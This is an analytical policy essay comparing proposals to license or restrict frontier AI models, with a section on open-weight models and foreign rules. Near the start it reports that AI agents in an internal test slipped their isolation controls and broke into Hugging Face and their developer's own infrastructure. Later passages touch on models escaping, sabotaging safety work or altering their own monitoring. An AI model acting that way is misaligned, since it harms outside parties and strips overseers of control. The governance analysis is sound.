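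A release licence would not apply to a model that a company keeps for internal use. The requirement might encourage companies to keep models internal, since staff could still use them for programming and research without applying for a licence. Thieves could steal such a model, and it could escape or sabotage the company's safety work. The public would bear those risks while getting the benefits late or not at all. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

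This kind of harm has already happened. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that its agents broke into Hugging Face, without being told to target it, during an internal test with reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

A rule on internal use needs its own trigger, because internal use has no launch date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes research, in which the company contains models in isolated environments, from internal deployment, in which it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely. A law could require approval when a model moves from research to internal deployment, or when it first gets permission to change the systems that train or monitor it. Requiring approval for every experiment would be unworkable and would delay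 all research, including safety research.

British law has the same gap. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists what is missing: controls on training and internal deployment, a definition of acceptable risk, and a power to stop a model.

### Where the idea came from

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and more than 20 colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out the case that most later proposals build on. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model can fail, and that abilities spread quickly once one developer has them. The paper therefore proposed safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting to give regulators advance notice of new developments. Licensing was one option for enforcement,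 though the paper warned that it could entrench big companies.

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a U.S. Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. A later bill in the 118th Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. None of these proposals became law.

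### The bills now before Congress

In 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before selling them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the department has supercomputers and experience with national security research, but says an energy agency controlling access to the market is likely to draw objections.

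The bill makes taking part in the programme a condition of deployment but does not set a score that a model must reach. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, based on the test results. The bill therefore postpones deciding how much danger is acceptable until there is evidence. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and it would have to evaluate damage to jobs, competition and civil liberties as well as physical dangers. The bill does not weigh a model's benefits against any of these harms. This could matter a lot for jobs, because a model that makes workers much more productive may also put some of them out of work.

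The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as covering subjects from workforce training to international standards. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists two terms that became central to the later bill: "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and "independent verification organization", a private body that judges whether a developer has achieved those levels. The draft therefore left Congress to define what was acceptable and outside verifiers to apply the definition.

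Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan as a sponsor. The bill adopts the net-value rule by defining mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. It sets no fixed ceiling on risk, so on a literal reading a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe could meet the standard if its expected benefits were large enough.

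Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when deploying it and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, which over three years has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI, would also have to publish a framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

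The verifier gets access to the developer's records, staff and systems. Its review covers internal use as well as released models, and it reports at least every six months. If it recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that response is enough. If the verifier finds an unacceptable and imminent danger, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

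None of this amounts to a licence for a model. Large developers need a current registration to operate, but it covers only matters such as their address, owners and contacts. The fines of up to $1 million a day for very large developers apply to failures such as not hiring a verifier, denying it access or misleading it, but the bill does not list unacceptable risk itself as grounds for these fines. Officials would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Unless those rules were strict enough, a developer could receive a bad report, publish it, disagree with it and carry on.

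A well-funded company that sold nothing would also be exempt from the framework and audit requirements, because it would fall below the $50 million revenue threshold however much it spent. This gap would be serious if developers started keeping their best models to themselves. Officials could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, even though better training methods will make smaller models more dangerous.

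The definition of catastrophic risk leaves the baseline unclear. It covers weapons assistance "that is not publicly available", which might exclude help that a rival's public model already gives. But a separate exemption for public information applies only to information people can get from a source other than a foundation model. A developer would prefer to rely on the definition's wording, while a cautious verifier would prefer the exemption's.

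### Emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover only certain users or uses, or apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying the order could cost up to $10 million a day.

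Anthropic would have been much better off under these rules in June. The secretary would have had to describe the danger with reasonable particularity and state what would end the order. Officials would have had to give notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. The section would also bar federal officials from restricting a model on these grounds by any other means. But the June letter cited foreign military intelligence, which officials could argue was a different ground.

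A verifier considers whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk, but at this stage the secretary needs to find only that the risk is imminent. The bill defines an imminent risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since catastrophic risk already means a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, a model that poses such a chance today arguably qualifies, even if no attack is close. Congress could fix this by requiring the harm to be imminent, not just the risk.

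The secretary must include a technical assessment only if the department has already published relevant methods. A secretary who wanted full discretion would therefore have a reason not to publish any.

### Senate talks and the proposed ban

Senators were negotiating a different approach in September. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that a bill involving Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Republican leader, John Thune, might appear within days. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the bill would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state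 AI laws.

Under a duty like this, the secretary, and eventually the courts, would decide what was reasonable, without a number set in advance. Courts usually compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, so a developer could argue that blocking millions of legitimate users is too great a burden. Benefit would therefore be considered indirectly, and only after a dispute had begun.

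The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would set the acceptable level of dangerous capability at zero for the systems it covers. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that it would also pause advanced development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits.

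If a mistake could kill everyone, a ban is easier to justify than a licence, because no later benefit could make up for the loss. The ban's weakness is its definition of what is prohibited. If the precursor traits already describe existing models, as Reason's headline suggests, the law would remove benefits people have now to prevent a danger that may come from something quite different.

### A proposal for hazard levels and resident examiners

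*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the government define what counts as dangerous and place its own staff inside the companies. It lists no author, sponsor or bill number and contains no statutory text, so it is a policy proposal that commits nobody in Congress. The news outlet NOTUS linked to it in a newsletter on 17 November.

The paper argues that the United States should apply to AI the methods it already uses for other dangerous technology. Nuclear facilities are sorted into hazard categories with matching safeguards, and Pentagon staff work inside contractors' factories to catch problems before weapons fail. AI developers, by contrast, write their own standards, and outsiders usually get involved after something has gone wrong.

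The proposed hazard scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write it, test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Each level would have its own required safeguards.

Teams of federal examiners would then work permanently at the companies building the most advanced models, as they do at big banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check during development that the safeguards matched the hazard level and protected the model from theft and misuse. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions.

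The last part applies only to military and intelligence uses. The document says the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million on bringing in commercial AI in 2025, and argues that legal protections designed for makers of traditional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail. High-risk systems would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before use. Contractors would have to disclose known risks, the limits of their testing and serious incidents. Contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly ignored warnings or misrepresented their systems could face penalties and have to pay for the resulting harm.

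Federal agencies would therefore set the acceptable level of risk by deciding which safeguards are enough at each hazard level. The document gives benefits no role in that decision, although it opens by acknowledging that the same models could help cure diseases. Two models with the same hazard level would need the same safeguards even if one were far more useful. This makes it harder to argue for exceptions, but somebody would still have to consider benefits when choosing how strict the safeguards should be.

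Resident examiners would probably do more about internal use than any other proposal here. They could see a model months before release and notice if staff switched off monitoring to meet a deadline. But the document does not specify whether they could stop a training run or a release, what would happen to a model that no safeguard could make safe, or how a company could appeal. It also does not specify who would examine companies that build dangerous models without qualifying as the most advanced. Examiners who spend years in one company may start to adopt its views, so the government would need to rotate them, as it does with resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

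*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, Just Security, 2026) also concentrates on the process. Martin and Kelly argue that the government can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. For example, a rule might forbid any model to alter its own monitoring system. An inspector could check compliance from logs without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but compliance with every such rule would not show whether a model was safe enough to release.

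| Proposal | Who sets the acceptable level | Does benefit count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Congress, later, after the Energy Secretary's recommendation | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress sets the test, and licensed verifiers apply it | Yes, except in emergency orders |
| Senate duty of care | The commerce secretary and the courts | Probably, through what is "reasonable" |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, at zero for banned systems | No |
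| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies, through hazard levels | Not in applying the levels |

### Accountability against delay

The main attraction of a licence is that somebody has to sign it, so voters and courts would know who had approved a model and on what evidence. Every developer would also face the same written test. The arrangement that critics call an unwritten licence had neither advantage.

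The drawback of requiring approval is delay, which partly harms safety because defenders have to wait too. Besides giving defenders early access, a regulator could shorten the wait by starting its review during training and by approving routine updates within days if the last full review was recent.

Staffing may be a tighter constraint than the law. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and each needs 15 specialists for six weeks. That would take three full-time teams, or 45 people. At $300,000 each, they would cost $13.5 million a year, more than the American testing centre's $10 million budget. Developers spend far more than this, so a government could easily recover the money through application fees. Finding 45 people who are skilled enough and don't already work for a developer would be harder.

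### Private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act deals with the shortage by letting approved private bodies, which can hire on better terms than the civil service, do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also favours rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices.

A developer may choose the most lenient verifier. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for the same problem in pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some readings checked again. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

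The bill includes some of these protections. Verifiers must show independence from the industry, and the Commerce Department can order a second assessment to check the first. The department must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified fail the standard, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the developer still chooses the verifier. Assigning verifiers at random would cost little and seems an obvious improvement. People harmed by a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. That immunity may persuade firms to enter a risky business, but it also gives them one less reason to be careful.

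Private verification would also start slowly. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, officials would have until late August to write the rules. If they licensed the first verifier six months later, very large developers would have until early 2029 to hire one. By comparison, Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months.

### Capture, free speech and obsolete rules

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard's 2023 reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, argues that licensing would concentrate a powerful technology in a few companies and governments. Fixed costs do favour big firms. A $20 million application would take 0.1% of annual revenue from a developer earning $20 billion and 40% from one earning $50 million. Exempting small companies helps, but only a rule based on a model's capability would spare them without also exempting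 dangerous models. Big firms can also influence the rules. Biometric Update cites Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who has repeatedly warned that the largest companies could shape federal AI policy. A public standard, outside scrutiny of exemptions, and limits on officials taking jobs with developers would make such influence harder.

Developers might also argue that requiring a licence violates their right to free speech. American courts are very suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system because the censors did not have to decide quickly, get prompt court review or carry the burden of proof. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for similar reasons that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was unlawful, though the court later withdrew that opinion.

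Courts have not settled whether running an AI model counts as speech. A government could argue that it is regulating what a product does, such as breaking into computers, not the opinions it expresses. That argument is stronger for a limit on autonomous hacking than for a ban on answering questions about viruses. If courts applied the film cases, a government could easily add a deadline and a right of appeal, but moving the burden of proof to the government would remove much of what distinguishes a licence from a recall.

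Rules that depend on methods nobody has yet developed may be as bad as obsolete ones. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes this criticism of several key requirements in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. The criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act's central test. Nobody can reliably add up a model's benefits or estimate the probability of a catastrophe, so a verifier could give almost any answer in good faith.

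Expiry dates guard against both problems. Congress would have to review the Energy Department programme after seven years, a very long time in this field. The FRONTIER Act would have officials review the rules for frameworks every year and revoke a verifier's licence once technology had made its methods obsolete. A six-month licence would force regular review of each model but create more work for the regulator.

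### What the companies want

Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency went further than OpenAI's recent documents. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, cites concerns about cyberattacks, biological misuse and AI that speeds up its own development. Its October sequel calls for uniform rules on transparency and accountability, and stronger public institutions to test models before deployment. Such testing need not come with the power to block deployment. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If a regulator had to approve that documentation, the requirement would in effect be a licence for training.

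Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety cases are adequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation and argues that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. This argument supports a binding rule, though not necessarily a licence for every release.

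Google told the Commerce Department in 2023 that it would rather have a central body such as NIST advise existing regulators than have a new "Department of AI". This arrangement would be more compatible with mandatory standards than with a single licensing agency, and it conflicts directly with the Sanders bill.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) takes one of the clearest positions. It calls for mandatory government testing and independent assessment before release of models "at the true frontier". It also proposes legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous capabilities. The government would keep authority over the requirements but build on the industry's methods. Microsoft would still sell computing power and software under almost any such system, so it may lose less by supporting one than a company that depends on selling its own models.

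### Prospects after the November elections

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September and none had reached the floor. LegiScan listed the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

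They would do so in a different Congress, since Democrats won both houses by wide margins, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already published principles that include a federal role in testing. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. The poll does not show support for licensing, because almost any rule could count as a guardrail.

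President Trump would still have to sign a law, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. The June executive order expressly ruled out its use to create a mandatory licence. But the Commerce Department has since shown that it wants the power to stop a model, and a statute would give that power a safer legal basis than export controls. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that both parties seemed to support safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and incident reporting. A law that combines such requirements with an emergency power looks considerably more likely in 2027 than one that requires a licence for every frontier model.

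## Open-weight models and developers in other countries

An American licence would bind American developers but not Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Anyone can download that model, including people Anthropic would never allow to use Mythos 5. The benefit of a national limit therefore depends partly on what people can get elsewhere.

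If an equally capable model is free to download, blocking the domestic one prevents little harm, because attackers will use the other. Honest users can switch too, but many of them, unlike attackers, work for organisations that restrict which software they may run. The block may then hinder more defenders than attackers.

If no such model exists yet, the restriction delays wider access to the capability. Suppose, with invented figures, that it prevents $60 million of expected harm a month, costs honest users $40 million a month, and costs $60 million to set up. The net gain is $20 million a month, so the restriction more than recovers its setup cost only if an open-weight model takes more than three months to catch up. If the monthly figures were reversed, a longer delay would increase the loss, unless defenders used the time to make repairs that outlast the restriction.

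### How much time a restriction buys

One way to estimate the time is to measure the gap between the date a closed model first reached the ability in question and the date people could first download a model that matched it. That gap is a rough forecast of the next one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it using an index of general capability. Setting a limit on hacking requires a gap measured on hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published one in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry made a separate estimate for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The newest evidence is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December.

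| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 175 days |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

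The last row is based on few attempts. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one simulated network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. These results make a large gap between the models unlikely, but they don't show that either is better.

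GPT-6 Astra, which can break into AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, went on sale on 3 September. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one with the same ability should appear between early January and early April 2027. A restriction starting on the release date would have covered that whole period, while one starting in early December would cover only the last one to four months. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed Zero Energy, so open-weight models haven't caught up yet. Martin relays a forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027.

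The estimate can be wrong. A model that is close behind overall can be far behind in the ability that matters. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure. But on a simulated 32-step attack, according to NIST, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring models from different years with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be shorter than it found.

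The gap may also be closing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by an organisation that campaigns for open software, estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But Raschka's figures since 2024 show no steady decline. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

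A restriction might itself lengthen the gap. Most of the closed models in these comparisons were sold publicly, so other developers could study them and train on their answers, which they can't do with a model they can't access. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, a government that sees models during training has more warning than the public dates suggest.

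### What changes when anyone can download the model

The developer of an open-weight model has no control over its users, and attackers may not even have to remove the safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but complied when the testers asked again. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of them, and each successful attack cost about $42.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, which makes a mistaken approval much more expensive. Suppose a model causes $100 million of harm a month. If the model is closed and officials withdraw it after two months, the mistake costs $200 million. If it is open-weight and it takes 18 months to build defences against it, the mistake costs $1.8 billion. Suppose also that wrongly blocking either model would cost $200 million. The government should then block the open-weight model if the chance that it is dangerous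 is above 10%, compared with 50% for the closed model, because wrongly approving the open-weight model costs nine times as much as wrongly blocking it.

The loss from wrongly blocking an open-weight model is the least reliable number in that sum. AISI lists benefits that closed models can't fully match. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model, and rely on a version that no company can change or discontinue, and some safety research requires the weights. Few of these benefits appear in anyone's revenue. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnosing diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone.

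These examples are better arguments for openness in general than for publishing the most capable models. A cassava model small enough for a phone would be far below a sensible limit on hacking ability. Hugging Face is a stronger example of why publishing the most capable models can help. Its staff could not get help from frontier models while OpenAI's agents were inside its systems. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's defence included GLM-5.2, which was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release.

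### The American exemption

The White House left open-weight models out of the review framework it showed to companies on 4 August 2026, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering models made by American companies. The exemption may be temporary. Officials told the companies that they would not test such models for now, according to 高, and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that exempt models could face review later if their abilities increased sharply.

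Eleven days before that meeting, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other technology companies published a letter against broad restrictions (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). They argued that "premature restrictions" would weaken competition and push users towards Chinese AI (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). They also expect open models to improve security and speed up innovation. OpenAI added its name, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The arguments may be right even though some signatories have an obvious commercial interest; Nvidia, for example, sells chips to whoever runs a model.

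Good evidence supports the argument about China. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, came out four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro and scores below it on Raschka's index. Unless Ergo is unusually good at something dangerous, holding it back would have kept little from attackers and given American companies another reason to build on Kimi. This shows that the exemption does little harm while American open-weight models are behind, but it would not justify exempting one that was ahead.

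The security argument is more evenly balanced. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated and said the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". In his example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different periods, since a defence may eventually reach everyone but come too late for the first victims.

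The companies' argument is weakest against a review as mild as this one. The review is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days, so it is very unlikely to cause American companies to lose the market to Chinese ones. It would also do more good for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because published weights can't be recalled. If officials wait for an exempt model's abilities to jump before reviewing it, they may not learn of the jump until the model is public.

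A better exemption would depend on the model's capabilities. A developer could publish weights without review if a short test showed that the model was no more dangerous than the best one already available to download. Ergo would probably pass, but an American open-weight model that could solve Zero Energy would not. Officials would then have a few weeks to warn defenders or ask the developer to wait. As with any test of marginal risk, they would also have to track the total risk across releases.

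### China

American reviews don't cover Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, so people outside China also depend on the Chinese government's rules. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. A Chinese technical standard from 2024, TC260-003, requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

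The forbidden questions mostly concern politics, discrimination and illegal content. The standard therefore sets a measurable balance for speech but leaves open how much a model may help with hacking or weapons. The rules apply to services inside China, not to copies of a model that people run abroad. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks in AISI's tests, which suggests that the rules put little pressure on developers to prevent this kind of misuse.

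The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. For urgent risks whose potential harm is severe and hard to reverse, it recommends dangerous-capability tests before deployment, capability thresholds set in advance, and a way to roll back or shut down the system after deployment. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu. The paper does not represent any government's position.

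That puts the limit before the release and calls for regular reassessment, but it sets no numbers and does not name an authority that could refuse a release. Its recommendations are also awkward for Chinese developers, because nobody can roll back a model that people have downloaded. A government that took the advice literally would be strictest with open-weight models, but few governments are ready to do that. Of the 24 countries the researchers assessed, fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for governing open-source AI.

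China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners using a model through a website or app. The American order against Anthropic, by contrast, cut off foreign users of a model that never left the company's computers. The Chinese draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

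The draft lists the technologies that need permission but not the grounds on which officials could refuse it. It is unclear whether a model's danger to foreigners would count, although the commerce ministry gives preventing misuse as one of its aims. If the simpler licensing covers weights that a company is publishing for the first time, Beijing could delay the next Kimi model. Any estimate of how much time an American or British restriction gains would then depend partly on a Chinese licensing decision.

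### Britain

Britain can test models but has no law that lets it stop one, and the leading developers are in other countries. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, is therefore seeking agreement with other governments first. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British law.

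The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could reach most of the companies that matter, which a British law alone could not do. But the group decides by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding. The proposal sets one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI. A hacker using Kimi K3.1 Pro would not violate this principle, because the hacker is in full control of the model. The proposal doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be while remaining under human control, what the independent checks would measure, or what would happen to a developer that failed them.

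### Agreeing only on the extremes

Other campaigners ask governments to agree on less. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists and former politicians launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks for an international agreement, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. The World Internet Conference lists what such initiatives aim to prevent: unauthorised self-replication, deception, power-seeking, cyberattacks and help in producing weapons. Countries that disagree about the value of innovation may still agree to prevent these, because hardly anyone would accept them for any benefit.

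For the same reason, red lines do little to settle the trade-off between preventing misuse and allowing beneficial use in ordinary cases. A ban on helping people make biological weapons doesn't determine how many virology questions the public may ask, or how many vaccine researchers a classifier may block.

Even the extremes are hard to define. In a 2024 statement issued in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists included a red line against any AI system able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. Read literally, that probably rules out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as able to attack well-protected systems without human help. Governments could ban a product already on sale, or reinterpret the line as forbidding the attacks themselves, not the ability to carry them out. That reading is easier to accept, but it gives governments no reason to stop a release.

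Enforcing rules across countries would require controlling access to something they want. Belfield proposes an international agency that would check national rules on frontier AI. Only certified countries could import advanced chips. Many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. The plan could slow the training of future models, but it could not recall published weights, and it would have less effect on China as Chinese companies improve their own chips.

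### Revising a limit

If open-weight models trail restricted ones by only a few months, a limit can lose its purpose soon after it takes effect. The simplest remedy is to review limits on fixed dates. With reviews every six months, an open-weight model could match the restricted one the day after a review, and the limit would hold back honest users for six months with little benefit. The average delay would be three months. That delay hurts defenders, and a fixed schedule also harms the public if a new danger appears between reviews. More frequent reviews would help both groups but would favour big developers, which can spare staff to prepare for them.

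A trigger tied to rival models works faster. The rule might require officials to reconsider a restriction within 30 days if independent testers find that an open-weight model matches the restricted one on the tests that justified it. AISI's December result would have triggered a review of Mythos 5. Officials might reasonably have let more security firms use the model against networks like the simulated ones. They would have had less reason to drop user monitoring, which is a small burden on defenders and which Moonshot can't do at all.

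The trigger should start a review rather than lift the limit automatically, since otherwise the least careful developer in the world would set every country's standard. If the tests miss something that only the restricted model can do, lifting the limit could expose potential victims to harm. The rules also become somewhat less predictable for developers, because a competitor's release could change them at any time. A trigger can also tighten a limit, for instance when a new tool makes an old model much better at attacks.

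Early access for defenders makes better use of the time, but the fixes they publish can also help attackers, because a fix shows where the flaw is. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A head start therefore has to be long enough for programmers to write the fix and for people to install it. Organisations that update slowly are harmed most, along with small and foreign defenders who don't get early access. Repair teams also have limited capacity. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that a wave of serious disclosures in October had left security responders strained.

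AI work on breaking encryption may need a limit that ends once defences have changed. Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude for such work, after reports that the National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb it. The natural time to lift the block is when most organisations have switched to the newer encryption standards. Until then, cryptographers lose a tool for checking whether systems are safe. The block should also be reviewed as soon as a downloadable model gains the same ability, because it would then protect hardly anyone but still hinder cryptographers.
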